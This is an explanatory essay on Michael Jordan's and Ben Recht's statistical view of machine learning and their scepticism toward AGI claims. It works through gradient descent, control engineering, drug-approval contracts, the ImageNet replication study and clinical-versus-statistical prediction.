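# Machine Learning as Statistics and Optimization: Michael Jordan, Ben Recht and the Case Against AGI Claims

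## What does it mean to call machine learning statistics and optimization?

In machine learning, engineers fit a program to data instead of writing its rules by hand. Michael I. Jordan and Benjamin Recht, who made their names in the field at the University of California, Berkeley, hold the statistical view, which is that machine learning is best analysed as statistics, optimization and control engineering, and that talk of "intelligence" misleads. They also use this view to reject claims about artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, while superintelligence means AI that would far exceed the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. This description of machine learning could be accurate and still leave open whether AGI or a catastrophe is likely.

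Statistics here means drawing conclusions about a population from a sample. Optimization is the search for the settings that give the best value of some number. Control engineering, which is unrelated to containing AI, is the design of systems that measure a process and act on it to keep it on course.

### The missing column

In *The Irrational Decision*, Recht describes a machine-learning problem as filling in a spreadsheet. Henry Farrell's review *AI has limits, even if many AI people can't see them* (2026) quotes the passage at length. Each row is an example of some kind of thing, and the kind doesn't matter. One column is special, and a batch of new rows is about to arrive with that column blank. The task is to write a formula, before seeing the new rows, that will fill it in. The formula may weight the other columns and add them up, check whether a value passes some threshold, multiply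 or divide.

Recht describes a procedure that he calls "more or less the art of machine learning." He pretends that the last row's special entry is missing and tries many formulas for guessing it. The last row isn't unusual, so the same exercise works for every row, and he keeps the formula that guesses best overall.

Hardt and Recht's graduate textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives a real example using abalone, a kind of sea snail. The ordinary column holds the number of rings on the shell, and the special column holds the sex. The best formula predicts "male" for up to eight rings and "female" for nine or more. It makes many mistakes because males and females have similar ring counts, but it does better than guessing.

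The general recipe needs a little notation. Let x_i stand for the ordinary entries in row i, y_i for the special entry, and f for the formula, which contains adjustable numbers known as parameters. A loss function puts a number on each error, larger for worse ones. Training means choosing the parameters that minimise the average loss over the n rows:

(1/n) Σ loss(f(x_i), y_i)

This average is the objective function, the number that training is meant to minimize (or, in other problems, maximize). It stands in for the quantity the user cares about, the average loss on rows that nobody has seen yet. Hardt and Recht split that quantity into the loss on the training rows plus the generalization gap, which is the difference between the loss on unseen rows and the loss on training rows. Optimization deals with the training loss, while the gap is a matter for statistics. Theorems about the gap need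 an assumption about where the data come from, most commonly that old and new rows are independent draws from the same source. Generalization means doing well on cases that were not used in training. The usual way to check it is to set some rows aside, train on the rest, and measure the loss on the held-out rows.

### A fit by hand

Take three rows, (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 5), with x first and y second, and allow only formulas of the form y = wx. The single parameter is w. Under the squared loss, ½(wx − y)², the average loss is

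L(w) = (1/6)[(w − 2)² + (2w − 3)² + (3w − 5)²]

and its slope at any value of w is (14w − 23)/3. The 14 is the sum of the squared x values and the 23 is the sum of the products of x and y. Gradient descent, the standard search method, moves w a short way in the downhill direction, works out the slope again at the new place, and repeats.

The starting point is w = 0, where the slope is −23/3, or about −7.67. With a step size of 0.1, w rises by 0.767. The slope there is about −4.09, so w rises by another 0.409, to 1.176.

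| Steps taken | w | Slope | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −7.67 | 6.333 |
| 1 | 0.767 | −4.09 | 1.827 |
| 2 | 1.176 | −2.18 | 0.545 |
| 10 | 1.640 | −0.01 | 0.036 |
| Optimum | 1.643 | 0 | 0.036 |

The slope is zero where 14w = 23, so the optimum is w = 23/14, about 1.64. Each step leaves about 53% of the distance to the optimum. If the step size were 0.5 instead of 0.1, w would overshoot by a wider margin every time.

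Recht's trick of hiding one row at a time gives a held-out test. Without the third row, the best w is 8/5, which predicts 4.8 when the true value is 5. Without the second row, the prediction is 3.4 and the true value is 3. Without the first, the prediction is about 1.62 and the true value is 2. The average loss on the hidden rows is 0.058, compared with 0.036 when w is fitted to all three rows. Held-out loss is typically higher because w was not fitted to the hidden rows.

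The same method applies with a billion parameters. Each parameter has its own slope, and gradient descent adjusts them all at once. If the loss is convex (roughly, bowl-shaped), gradient descent with a suitable step size will reach the lowest point. A neural network is a formula built from many layers of simple weighted sums, and its loss is generally not convex. There is then no general guarantee of reaching the lowest point, although the method works well in practice.

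The perceptron shows why the choice of vocabulary matters to Recht. Frank Rosenblatt's 1957 machine read images of 20 by 20 pixels, computed a weighted sum of the pixels, and sorted each image into one of two classes by the sign of the sum. When it got an image wrong, it adjusted the weights. The *New York Times* reported in 1958 that the Navy expected the device to walk, talk, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence, which told readers very little about what it could do. Hardt and Recht show that its learning rule is gradient descent on a particular loss, taking one randomly chosen example at a time, and that this "stochastic" version is still the field's standard method. They consider today's practice surprisingly close to the pattern classification of the 1960s, with a few notable innovations. The mathematical description of the perceptron was more informative than the newspaper's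 because it came with a theorem about how many mistakes the machine would make.

### Predicting the next word

A language model is a model trained first to predict the next piece of text, and usually trained further to be useful. The spreadsheet describes the first stage without any changes. Each row holds a stretch of text, and the special column holds the word that came next (in practice a token, which may be a word or a fragment of one). The text already contains the answers, so nobody has to fill in that column by hand, which lets developers train on enormous quantities of text.

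The formula f now gives a probability for every word in the vocabulary, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually followed. Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University define this "log loss" for classification in general, and next-word prediction is classification with a very large number of classes. Log loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.11 if the model gave the right word a probability of 0.9, 0.69 if it gave 0.5, and 4.61 if it gave 0.01.

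Gradient descent works as before. Suppose the vocabulary has only three words and the model starts with a score of zero for each, which the usual conversion turns into a probability of one third. The loss is 1.10. Its slope is −2/3 for the right word's score and +1/3 for each of the others, so a step of size 1 raises the right word's score and lowers the other two. The right word's probability rises to 0.58 and the loss falls to 0.55. In a real model, a network with billions of parameters produces the scores, and an algorithm called backpropagation computes the slope for each parameter. The objective is still the average loss from the spreadsheet.

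### When actions change the data

So far the predictions have left the world alone. An abalone has the same sex whatever the formula guesses. Control engineering deals with systems whose outputs alter what they will measure next, and the University of Illinois' *ECE 486 Control Systems* begins with the most familiar of them, the thermostat, which holds a room at a set temperature while doors open and the weather changes. Recht (2018), in *Total Control*, writes such systems as a rule for moving from one moment to the next:

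next state = dynamics(current state, input, disturbance)

For the thermostat, the state is the room's temperature, the input is the heating, and an open door is a disturbance.

Suppose it is 0°C outside, a room loses a tenth of its temperature every hour, and the thermostat supplies 0.4 degrees of heating per hour for each degree below the target of 20. The room will settle at 16, where the heating matches the hourly loss of 1.6 degrees. Nineteenth-century engineers had the same problem of missing the target with steam engines. The remedy is to respond also to the accumulated error, the running total of the gap between the target and the actual temperature. *Advanced Simplicity* (Recht, 2026) traces this idea to an 1868 paper by James Clerk Maxwell. While the room is too cold, the total keeps growing and the heating grows with it, so the room can settle only at 20.

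Recht points out that gradient descent is itself a controller of this accumulating kind. In the worked example, w after two steps is minus 0.1 times the sum of the two slopes. Optimization and control therefore share much of their mathematics.

A thermostat that works perfectly keeps a house at 20 degrees by running the heating high on cold days and low on mild ones. A formula fitted to its records to predict temperature from heating would give heating a weight of zero, and its predictions would be perfect as long as the thermostat stayed on. But it would mislead anyone deciding whether to switch the heating off, because it would still predict 20 degrees when the house would get cold. Testing the formula on held-out rows from the same records would not expose the problem, because the thermostat was controlling the heating in those rows too. Recht (2018), in *Make It Happen*, makes the general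 point that under feedback, every action changes the distribution of the observations.

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to take actions that earn a high numerical reward. Recht's version of the spreadsheet has two special columns, one for an action and one for a reward, and the task is to use the rest of the row to choose an action that makes the reward large. When actions have lasting effects, the objective becomes the expected total of the rewards over time. If the designer knows the dynamics, this is a standard problem in optimal control. Reinforcement learning deals with the case where the dynamics are unknown and the system has to learn by acting.

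*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) describes this as a now-standard stage of building a language model, which follows the initial training and uses rapidly growing amounts of computing power. In a common arrangement, the model writes several answers to, say, a mathematics problem, and a program checks which are correct. Training then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more probable and the others less probable. The special column now holds a score instead of the right word. The rows are the model's own writing, so each update changes the data for the next one.

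### What the recipe leaves open

The recipe specifies the data, the objective, the search method and the family of formulas to search. For y = wx, this is everything there is to know, since the finished model multiplies x by 1.64.

A richer family of formulas can contain many that fit the data equally well. The formula x²/2 − x/2 + 2 passes through all three points of the worked example, for a loss of zero. Adding c(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) leaves the loss at zero for any value of c, because the extra term is zero at each of those points. At x = 4, however, the prediction is 8 if c is 0, 14 if c is 1, and 2 if c is −1. A held-out row at x = 4 would determine c, but adding another term that is zero at all four points would bring the ambiguity back. The search method also affects which solution is found. Hardt and Recht show that where infinitely many solutions exist, gradient descent tends towards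 ones of low complexity. This general tendency is far from enough to determine which computation a large trained network performs. A model that adds two-digit numbers correctly might have stored every sum or might have found a way to carry digits, and its loss on two-digit problems would be the same.

Recht (2026) makes a similar point about reinforcement learning in *At least it's an ethos?*. He argues that optimal control problems of any length are far too hard to solve exactly, so a supposedly superintelligent optimizer would not be solving the problem set for it, and "What it's actually doing is anyone's guess." He is criticizing the idea that a cost function and enough computing power yield a universal decision-maker. But his remark applies equally to anyone who hopes to predict a model's behaviour from a correct account of its training, and AI-risk researchers join the argument on this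 point.

Researchers have to study the trained models to find out what reinforcement learning has changed. Soubki and colleagues showed that it can strengthen or weaken traits that the reward does not target, and their equations closely matched what happened in the language models they trained. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined the internal changes and found them small, gradual and concentrated in features related to formatting. Adjusting those features directly recovered around 80% of the improvement, which suggests that the training had mostly drawn out abilities the model already had. Other researchers have found that prolonged reinforcement learning can extend what a model is able to reason about. Researchers who chose the reward and the algorithm themselves still disagree about whether the training adds new abilities.

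## Why did Michael Jordan argue that the AI revolution had not happened?

In about 2004, Jordan's pregnant wife had an ultrasound scan. A geneticist pointed out white spots around the heart of the fetus, called them markers for Down syndrome, and put the risk at 1 in 20. Amniocentesis, a test on fluid drawn from the womb, would show whether the fetus had the syndrome, but it carried a roughly 1 in 300 risk of killing the fetus. Jordan traced the 1 in 20 figure to a British study from a decade earlier. The clinic's machine had a few hundred more pixels per square inch than the one in the study, so he told the geneticist that the spots were probably noise. She said this would explain why diagnoses had gone up when the new machine arrived. The couple declined the test and had a healthy girl.

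Jordan tells this story near the start of *Artificial Intelligence—The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet*, an essay he published in 2018 and republished in 2019 in the first issue of the *Harvard Data Science Review*. Conversable Economist's *Is AI Just Recycled Intelligence, Which Needs Economics to Help It Along?* (2019) quotes it at length.

This invented example shows how much a sharper machine could matter. Of 10,000 fetuses, 20 have Down syndrome. The old machine shows spots in 10 of those and in 190 of the others, so a fetus with spots has a 1 in 20 risk. The new machine adds specks of noise to a fifth of the scans that used to be clear. Spots now appear in 12 affected fetuses and 2,148 unaffected ones, and the risk falls to 1 in 180. If 300 women whose scans showed spots had amniocentesis, the test would kill about one fetus. It would find 15 cases with the old machine and fewer than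 two with the new one.

The British study may have been sound for its own machine, but doctors applied its result to a different one, which broke the assumption that old and new data come from the same source. Jordan uses the database term "provenance" for what was missing, a record of where data arose and whether the conclusions still apply. He calls this an engineering problem because the fault lay in how the medical system passed numbers around, and a better analysis of either data set alone would not have fixed it. He also roughly estimated that thousands of people worldwide had received the same diagnosis that day, and that some babies had died needlessly. He doesn't show his calculation, so the scale of the harm is uncertain.

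### Three projects under one name

Jordan complains that people use "AI" for three different projects. Human-imitative AI is the original goal, from the 1950s, of building a machine with human-like intelligence. Intelligence augmentation uses computers and data to extend what people can do. A search engine adds to their memory, for example, and machine translation helps them talk to people who speak other languages. Intelligent infrastructure is a web of computation, data and physical things that serves whole populations. His example is a medical system that would bring test results, device readings and research findings to the right doctor, and keep track of where each came from.

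The ultrasound failure was a failure of infrastructure. Jordan thought nobody yet had the principles for building such systems, so people were putting them together ad hoc. People had built bridges in much the same way before civil engineering existed, and some of them had collapsed.

Jordan argues that success at imitating human intelligence is neither sufficient nor necessary for solving the other problems, so a machine as intelligent as a person might not solve them along the way. His example of why it is not sufficient is that a transport system full of self-driving cars will need something like air traffic control, only far more complex, and human drivers have no skill of that kind to imitate. To show that it is not necessary, he points out that civil engineers did not start by trying to create an artificial bricklayer, and nobody who wanted a chemical factory first built an artificial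 chemist to design it.

Jordan has told the history of chemical engineering in two ways. In AIhub's *What is AI* (2021), a conversation with Stephen Hanson, he recalled that people built chemical factories before anyone had worked out all the science, and learned from what failed. In *A Collectivist, Economic Perspective on AI*, Jordan (2025) wrote that chemical and electrical engineers had Schrödinger's and Maxwell's equations at the foundation of their fields, while AI has no equivalent and "We are winging it." The earlier account fits the dates better, because universities had been teaching chemical engineering for more than thirty years when Schrödinger published his equation in 1926. If that discipline could develop without its fundamental equation, the lack of one in AI is less of an obstacle than Jordan suggests.

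The 2018 essay also contains a forecast. Jordan wrote that the field was "very far" from human-imitative AI, and he listed four of its classical goals as unsolved:

- bringing meaning and reasoning into language processing
- inferring and representing causality
- finding computationally workable ways to represent uncertainty
- building systems that formulate and pursue long-term goals

He added that computers would not match people at abstract reasoning about real-world situations "for the foreseeable future". His case for a new engineering discipline does not depend on any of this.

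### Recycled intelligence and the Martians

The journal printed eleven commentaries with the essay. In *Some Reflections on Michael Jordan’s article “Artificial Intelligence—The Revolution Hasn’t Happened Yet”*, Grosz (2019) praised Jordan for separating foundational understanding from engineering but thought his account of both the history and the engineering was incomplete.

The statistician David Donoho went further than Jordan. In a passage of *Comments on Michael Jordan’s Essay “The AI Revolution Hasn’t Happened Yet”* (2019) quoted by Conversable Economist, he argued that the successes of the previous decade came from recording what humans did and reusing their decisions. He called this "recycled" intelligence and denied that it extends what people can do. He observed that a spellchecker is as likely to introduce a memorable error into a careful speller's writing as to remove one. His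 description fits programs trained on human answers better than it fits reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts, which need not match anything a person wrote.

Another commentator, Brendan McCord, found it hard to imagine what intelligence other than the brain's could guide researchers. Jordan responded in his rejoinder, *Dr. AI or: How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Economics*, by imagining Martian computer scientists searching Earth for something intelligent to copy. Brains would impress them, but they would struggle to find the principles behind a hundred billion complicated cells. They might then notice that nearly every restaurant in a city has the ingredients for every dish it offers, day after day. This results from many small decisions by people who each have only a fraction of the information.

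The restaurants are good evidence that a group can do what none of its members could do alone, but weaker evidence against taking the brain as a guide, since a human brain makes each of those small decisions.

Jordan's other example is an app that recommends routes to the airport. It works well until many people use it, and then it sends them all down the same road. Jordan thinks it absurd for a company to collect ever more data about drivers to find out which of them are in a hurry. He would let drivers pay for the faster route. Each driver knows how much of a hurry they are in that morning, and reveals it by deciding whether to pay. Economists have made this argument about markets since Friedrich Hayek. Jordan wants engineers to build markets into their algorithms, with regulation, since he does not think that market forces cure everything.

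### The people behind the model

After language models arrived, Jordan applied the same reasoning to them. A chatbot seems like a single person, but its abilities come from text that a vast number of people wrote, and he thinks it can just as well be compared to a culture. In *How AI Fails Us*, Siddarth, Acemoglu, Jordan and colleagues similarly object to treating intelligence as autonomous when it is social.

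These writers need a reason to keep writing. Search engines had an implicit bargain with website owners: they used the owners' pages for free and sent them visitors in return. Chatbots answer questions themselves, so fewer people visit the sites. In November 2026, in Scaling Theory's *Michael I. Jordan on AI’s Knowledge Problem*, Jordan said that AI summaries had weakened the incentive to write Wikipedia, and described a market in which value would flow back to contributors. He also complained that, as in the ultrasound case, nobody tracks how old or representative a model's data is.

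In the 2025 paper, Jordan separates three sources of uncertainty. Statisticians study sampling uncertainty, which comes from seeing only part of a population and shrinks with more data. Economists study information asymmetry, where one party knows something and has a reason to hide it, and a larger sample does not generally help. The third source is uncertainty about provenance, for which computer scientists have tools. Jordan wants designers to handle all three together.

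One working example is United Masters, a music company that connects musicians with listeners and with brands. A musician gets paid as soon as a brand uses their song. Jordan reports that more than 1.5 million musicians have signed up. He sits on the company's board and advised on the design, so he is not neutral. The number of sign-ups also does not measure what the musicians earn.

Jordan's own theoretical work gives reasons to doubt that a market will benefit its users. In *On Three-Layer Data Markets*, Fallah, Jordan and colleagues (2024) model a user who gives data to platforms, which add noise to protect privacy and sell the result to a buyer. More competition between platforms helps the buyer and raises total welfare, but does not necessarily help the user. When there are two platforms, the buyer values the data highly and the user cares about privacy, the user gets no net benefit.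 A ban on selling data is best for the user only if every platform can cover its costs without selling any. If some cannot, a ban drives them out and the user loses their services. The user then does better if regulators ban sales by the low-cost platforms and make the others add a minimum amount of noise.

### A drug trial as a bet

The most detailed of these mechanisms is for drug approval. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) describes a regulator who wants to approve only drugs that work, and companies that know whether their own drugs do. In the example, a trial costs $10 million and leads to approval for 5% of ineffective drugs and 80% of effective ones.

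If approval brings in $100 million, a company with a useless drug can expect to lose $5 million (0.05 × 100 − 10 = −5), so it doesn't run the trial. If approval brings in $1 billion, the company can expect to make $40 million (0.05 × 1,000 − 10 = 40), so it does. Suppose there are 20 useless drugs for every effective one, and all of them are tested. On average, one useless drug is approved for every 0.8 effective ones, so 56% of the approved drugs do not work. The test has the same error rates in both cases, but the larger payoff leads companies with useless drugs to take it.

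The remedy is a contract that limits the company's profit according to the evidence. Before the trial, the company picks a rule f that turns the result Z into the most it may earn. The regulator allows any rule that satisfies

E[f(Z)] ≤ C whenever the drug is useless

where E is the average over possible results and C is the cost of the trial. Dividing f(Z) by C gives a number that averages at most 1 for a useless drug. Statisticians call such a number an e-value, and the larger it is, the stronger the evidence that the drug works. Bates and colleagues prove that a contract makes bluffing unprofitable on average exactly when its rules are e-values multiplied by C.

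A company that could earn at most R from its drug does best with an all-or-nothing rule, which pays R if the result passes a threshold and nothing otherwise. The condition then limits a useless drug's chance of passing to C/R, which is 10% for the $100 million drug and 1% for the $1 billion drug. The regulator does not need to know the size of the market, because the company has an incentive to choose the right threshold itself.

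| | Approval worth $100 million | Approval worth $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed test** | | |
| Chance of approving a useless drug | 5% | 5% |
| Expected profit from a useless drug | −$5 million | $40 million |
| Chance of approving an effective drug | 80% | 80% |
| **Contract** | | |
| Chance of approving a useless drug | 10% | 1% |
| Expected profit from a useless drug | $0 | $0 |
| Chance of approving an effective drug | 89% | 56% |

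The 89% and 56% figures are for normally distributed results and a trial of the same size. A company that knows its drug doesn't work now breaks even on average at best, and if it dislikes risk, it won't run the trial. But an effective drug with a large market also fails more often, unless its maker pays for a larger trial, which it can usually afford.

Bates and colleagues also examine simplified versions of the rules of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), assuming that the trials cost $50 million. If the agency requires two successful trials, a company testing a placebo should expect to lose money even when approval is worth $10 billion. If one success out of two is enough, the company's expected profit is $444 million. The FDA approved aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, after one of two trials produced a significant result. The calculation leaves out lawsuits, damaged reputations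 and reluctant insurers, and it assumes that the company is certain its drug is useless.

Real trials run for years, and a company can stop when the results look good. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) extends the contract to this case. The regulator can promise rewards when the accumulated evidence reaches certain levels. The evidence for a useless drug has at most a 1 in 10 chance of ever reaching level 10, and at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching level 20. If the regulator pays $50 million at level 10 and another $100 million at level 20, a company with a useless drug receives at most 5 + 5 = $10 million on average, which is what it paid to enter. The related work listed in the paper includes contracts to protect customers of AI services from a provider that secretly switches them to a worse model.

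### The forecast eight years on

In September 2021, The Institute (2021), a magazine of the engineering society IEEE, was still quoting Jordan's forecast about abstract reasoning. Fourteen months later, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which could answer questions, do students' homework and write convincing peer reviews of scientific papers, as The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* recounts. By late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI systems have proved some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics. Jordan's phrases "very far" and "for the foreseeable future" now look wrong.

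Of the four unsolved goals, the first has seen the most progress. A system that finds a new proof and writes it out is reasoning by any practical test available in 2018, though people can still doubt that a language model understands what it writes. Progress on pursuing long-term goals is more uneven. An agent can keep to a goal through a long programming job, but a person usually supplies the goal. The best agents also still fail at more than half of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of paid remote work.

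Jordan's argument about uncertainty is stronger. In the Scaling Theory interview he said that language models have no error bars and sound equally certain whatever anyone tells them. The second claim is too strong, because their answers do include hedges. But the probability a model assigns to the next word does not provide a margin of error for a medical risk. Jordan describes a related fault in AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins. For some kinds of protein with few laboratory measurements, its predictions can lead to confidence intervals that are much too narrow. Jordan and his collaborators developed a correction called prediction-powered inference, which uses a small set of local measurements to adjust for the model's errors. A clinic could similarly check an imported risk figure against its own confirmed cases.

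Causality is harder to score because part of the difficulty lies in the data. As with the thermostat's records, the data may not show what an action would do, however clever the reader. Even a more capable system would then have to run an experiment or bring in knowledge from elsewhere.

The part of Jordan's programme that deals with incentives would matter just as much if AGI arrived next year, so it is not evidence that AGI is far away. A company with a useless drug and a brilliant AI would still know something that the regulator does not, and it would have the same reason to keep quiet.

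The ultrasound story is a weaker argument against human-imitative AI than it looks. Jordan is right that better record-keeping would have caught the error without any artificial intelligence. But the error was actually caught by one intelligent person who had the time to look up an old study and compare two machines, and a 2026 model could do that reading for every patient. The artificial chemist analogy is also weaker now. In 2018 it mocked people who wanted to build human-like AI before the infrastructure, as if chemical engineers had tried to build an artificial chemist before chemical plants. Chemical engineers managed without an artificial chemist, but they never had the option of using one, whereas AI agents now write software, which is most of what Jordan's infrastructure would consist of.

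## Where does Ben Recht say machine learning works, and has that held up?

Recht tested whether machine learning's published successes were as impressive as they looked. In 2018, reinforcement learning researchers were competing to make simulated bodies, from a one-legged hopper to a humanoid, walk in a physics simulator called MuJoCo. Most of their methods used neural networks and had become very complicated. In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) instead tried random search, a method at least 50 years old.

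Their controller is a table of weights that turns the body's measurements directly into forces, and every weight starts at zero. The program shifts all the weights slightly in a random direction and runs the simulation, then shifts them the opposite way and runs it again. It repeats this for several random directions, then moves the weights towards the changes that earned more reward. The team refined this method by scaling each step by how much the rewards varied, putting the measurements on a common scale, and ignoring the least promising directions.

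The table gives the average number of simulated attempts needed to reach a target reward.

| Simulated body | Random search | Best of three rival methods |
|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 100 | 1,450 |
| Hopper | 1,973 | 8,640 |
| Half-cheetah | 1,707 | 4,250 |
| Ant | 20,800 | 30,000 |
| Walker | 24,000 | 14,250 |
| Humanoid | 142,600 | about 130,000 |

Random search won on four of the six bodies. It also trained the humanoid with at least 15 times less computing than the fastest competing method. Its average scores somewhat overstate its performance, because they come from three runs and the team chose the settings that did best on those same runs. Another method, Soft Actor-Critic, earned more than twice as much reward as random search on the half-cheetah when both had ten million time steps.

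Because the method needed so little computation, the team could repeat each experiment with 100 different random seeds, while other groups typically used fewer than ten. The method succeeded about 70% of the time, but only 20% of the time on the walker. Some humanoids ended up hopping on one leg or walking backwards. The team also found a fault in the scoring. The humanoid earned 5 points for every time step in which it did not fall over, so it could collect nearly 5,000 points in 1,000 steps by standing still, well above the 2,500 that one earlier group had set as its target for this walking task.

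Mania and colleagues wrote that reinforcement learning without a model of the system had not yet controlled physical machines outside research demonstrations. That is no longer true, because engineers now train neural networks in simulation and use them to control real four-legged robots walking over rough ground. Their 2018 experiment showed that the benchmark was too easy to justify the elaborate methods, but it did not show that the methods were useless.

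In the same year, Recht's survey *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* treated the subject as control engineering. His test case was the linear quadratic regulator, a textbook problem in which the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the input, plus noise, and the goal is to minimize a sum of squares. Anyone who knows the weights can calculate the best controller exactly, so learning methods can be compared with a known optimum. Methods that first estimated the weights from data needed far fewer trials than random search, which used only the total reward.

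### New photographs for an old test

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that researchers had used to compare image classifiers for almost ten years. They had tuned their models against the same test images all that time, so the models might have become good at those particular images and little else. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set to find out. (The authors appear in alphabetical order, and a footnote adds, "Ben did none of the work.")

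They collected 10,000 new photographs from the same website, Flickr, and a similar period, and paid online workers to check the labels under nearly the same instructions. Every model did worse on the new photographs. The best model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and that of AlexNet, the network that started the deep-learning boom in 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. On a second benchmark, CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points.

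The ranking of the models hardly changed. A straight line fitted the ImageNet results well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

So a model that scored ten points higher on the old test scored about eleven points higher on the new one. If years of tuning had only made models familiar with the old images, the later models would have lost most of their lead. Chance could not explain the drop in scores either, since with 10,000 images it moves a score by about one point in either direction.

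Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder. Workers had picked out the images that showed, say, a particular breed of dog, and the team recorded how many workers picked each image. When the team matched the new images to the old ones on this measure, accuracy fell by an average of 11.8 points. When they used only the images that workers picked most often, accuracy rose by 2.1 points. The labels were correct in both cases.

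The matching had a statistical flaw. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) pointed out that about ten workers per image give a noisy estimate, so some unclear photographs got into the new set because they happened to get generous workers. After correcting for this, they could attribute all but about 3.6 points of the fall to the new images being harder than they had seemed.

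Both experiments support Recht's picture of machine learning as an empirical craft, in which simple checks can overturn widely held beliefs. Standard theory gave no assurance that a test set would stay useful after ten years of reuse, but ImageNet scores still reliably showed which of two classifiers was better. They were much less reliable for predicting how often either would be right on new photographs.

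### The sweet spot

Recht's book *The Irrational Decision*, published in March 2026, argues that machine learning works in a "sweet spot" between two kinds of problem, as Henry Farrell explains in *AI has limits, even if many AI people can't see them*. If a problem has a clean mathematical solution, a programmer can write it down without machine learning. If a problem is too messy to predict, there is no pattern to learn. Machine learning suits the problems in between, which have enough regularity to learn from but no neat rule that anyone can state.

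*Reading Benjamin Recht's The Irrational Decision*, a favourable review, lists the five questions that Recht would ask before trying it:

- Do people generally expect a stable rule to exist?
- Is it impossible to write the program by hand?
- Can we collect a lot of data?
- Are mistakes cheap?
- Is there plenty of computing power?

Predicting a protein's structure from its sequence meets all five conditions. Driving is a harder case. Recht argues that nobody knows how to define "good driver" as a clean statistical outcome, and the reviewer adds that self-driving cars remain expensive and confined to a few places. But driverless taxis already carry paying passengers in several American cities, and their engineers got that far with partial measures of good driving, such as collisions per mile.

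The limits of the sweet spot also change over time. Bultheel (2026), reviewing *The Irrational Decision* for the Mathematical Association of America, gives recognising a face as a task that people do much better than computers. That was true for decades, but the best software now matches photographs of faces about as accurately as trained examiners. Farrell reads Recht as saying that the only sure way to find out whether machine learning can solve a problem is to solve it. If so, the sweet spot is more useful for explaining past successes than for predicting new ones.

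### Why the formula beats the expert

Recht's argument about limits starts from the work of the psychologist Paul Meehl, who in 1954 compared statistical formulas with the judgment of clinicians. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes the earliest study Meehl found. In the 1920s, the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored Illinois prisoners on 21 yes-or-no factors, such as whether they had ever held a job, and added up the points. When he predicted that a man would keep to his parole, he was right 86% of the time, compared with 85% and 80% for two prison psychiatrists. When he predicted a violation, he was right 51% of the time, compared with 30% and 51% for the psychiatrists, who could also answer "uncertain".

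Later studies reached the same conclusion. A 2000 review of 136 comparisons found the mechanical method clearly better in 46%, the two about equal in 48%, and the clinicians clearly better in under 6%. A 2006 review of 48 comparisons favoured statistical methods in 52% and clinicians in 10%.

Recht thinks this result is nearly built into the rules of the contest. Meehl considered only questions with a short list of possible answers, gave both sides the same data, and judged them by their average score. Suppose 100 prisoners have identical files and 30 of them will reoffend. A forecaster gives each a probability p, and the penalty is (p − y)², where y is 1 for a man who reoffends and 0 for one who does not. The average penalty is

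0.3(1 − p)² + 0.7p²

which is lowest at p = 0.3, the group's own rate. The penalty is then 0.21. An expert who says 0.1 for half the men and 0.5 for the other half, with no real information to separate them, gets 0.25.

Experts can beat the formula if they know something that is not in the file. Meehl's example was a professor who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has just broken a leg. Suppose ten of the 100 prisoners have some equivalent of a broken leg that guarantees they will not reoffend. An expert who notices can predict 0 for them and one third for everyone else, for a penalty of 0.20. But the formula does equally well once the file has a column for broken legs. Recht calls this "metrical determinism", meaning that choosing the measure of success also fixes the best procedure.

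The mathematics shows only that the best possible forecast is the true rate for each kind of file, which is less than Recht suggests when he says that statistical rules win "almost by definition". With 21 yes-or-no factors there are more than two million possible kinds of file, and Burgess had 1,000 men, so he could not find the true rates by counting. Studies had to show that adding up the points would come close enough to beat a psychiatrist, because the mathematics did not guarantee it. Recht himself warns that such rules become less accurate as the population changes, and that some medical risk scores stay in use for decades after they stop working well.

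### Goals that people do not share

In the book, Recht extends this to automation in general. If we can measure what people do better than machines, he writes, "then we can build machines to outperform people." He also holds that we cannot mechanise a task unless we can spell out its actions, outcomes and measurements.

Someone also has to choose the objective. Reboot's review *How We Became (Ir)rational* retells the book's story of economists who looked for the cheapest adequate diet during the Great Depression. (Reboot's team includes one of Recht's advisees.) The answer was flour, evaporated milk, cabbage, spinach and navy beans, which cost less than $40 a year. The method worked, but the objective didn't account for whether people would want to eat that diet.

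A better objective can fix the diet, but it cannot settle a dispute between people who want different things, such as parents who want a playground and shopkeepers who want a fire station. An optimizer can discard any plan that is worse for both groups than another, but choosing among the rest requires deciding how much each group matters. Jordan's markets would settle some disputes through payment, which gives more weight to people with more money.

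Most reviewers liked the book, and their criticisms are mainly about what it leaves out. Hedgecock, in *Messy people vs authoritarian systems*, complains that Recht mentions the ownership of data and systems without exploring it. This is a serious gap in a book about who sets the objective, because the owner usually sets it. Dan Davies, in *everything is a nail, or at least it ought to be*, agrees with Recht that the real work is deciding what to measure. But he also defends people who reshape problems to suit their tools, because someone who has just invented a tool is right to look for ways to use it.

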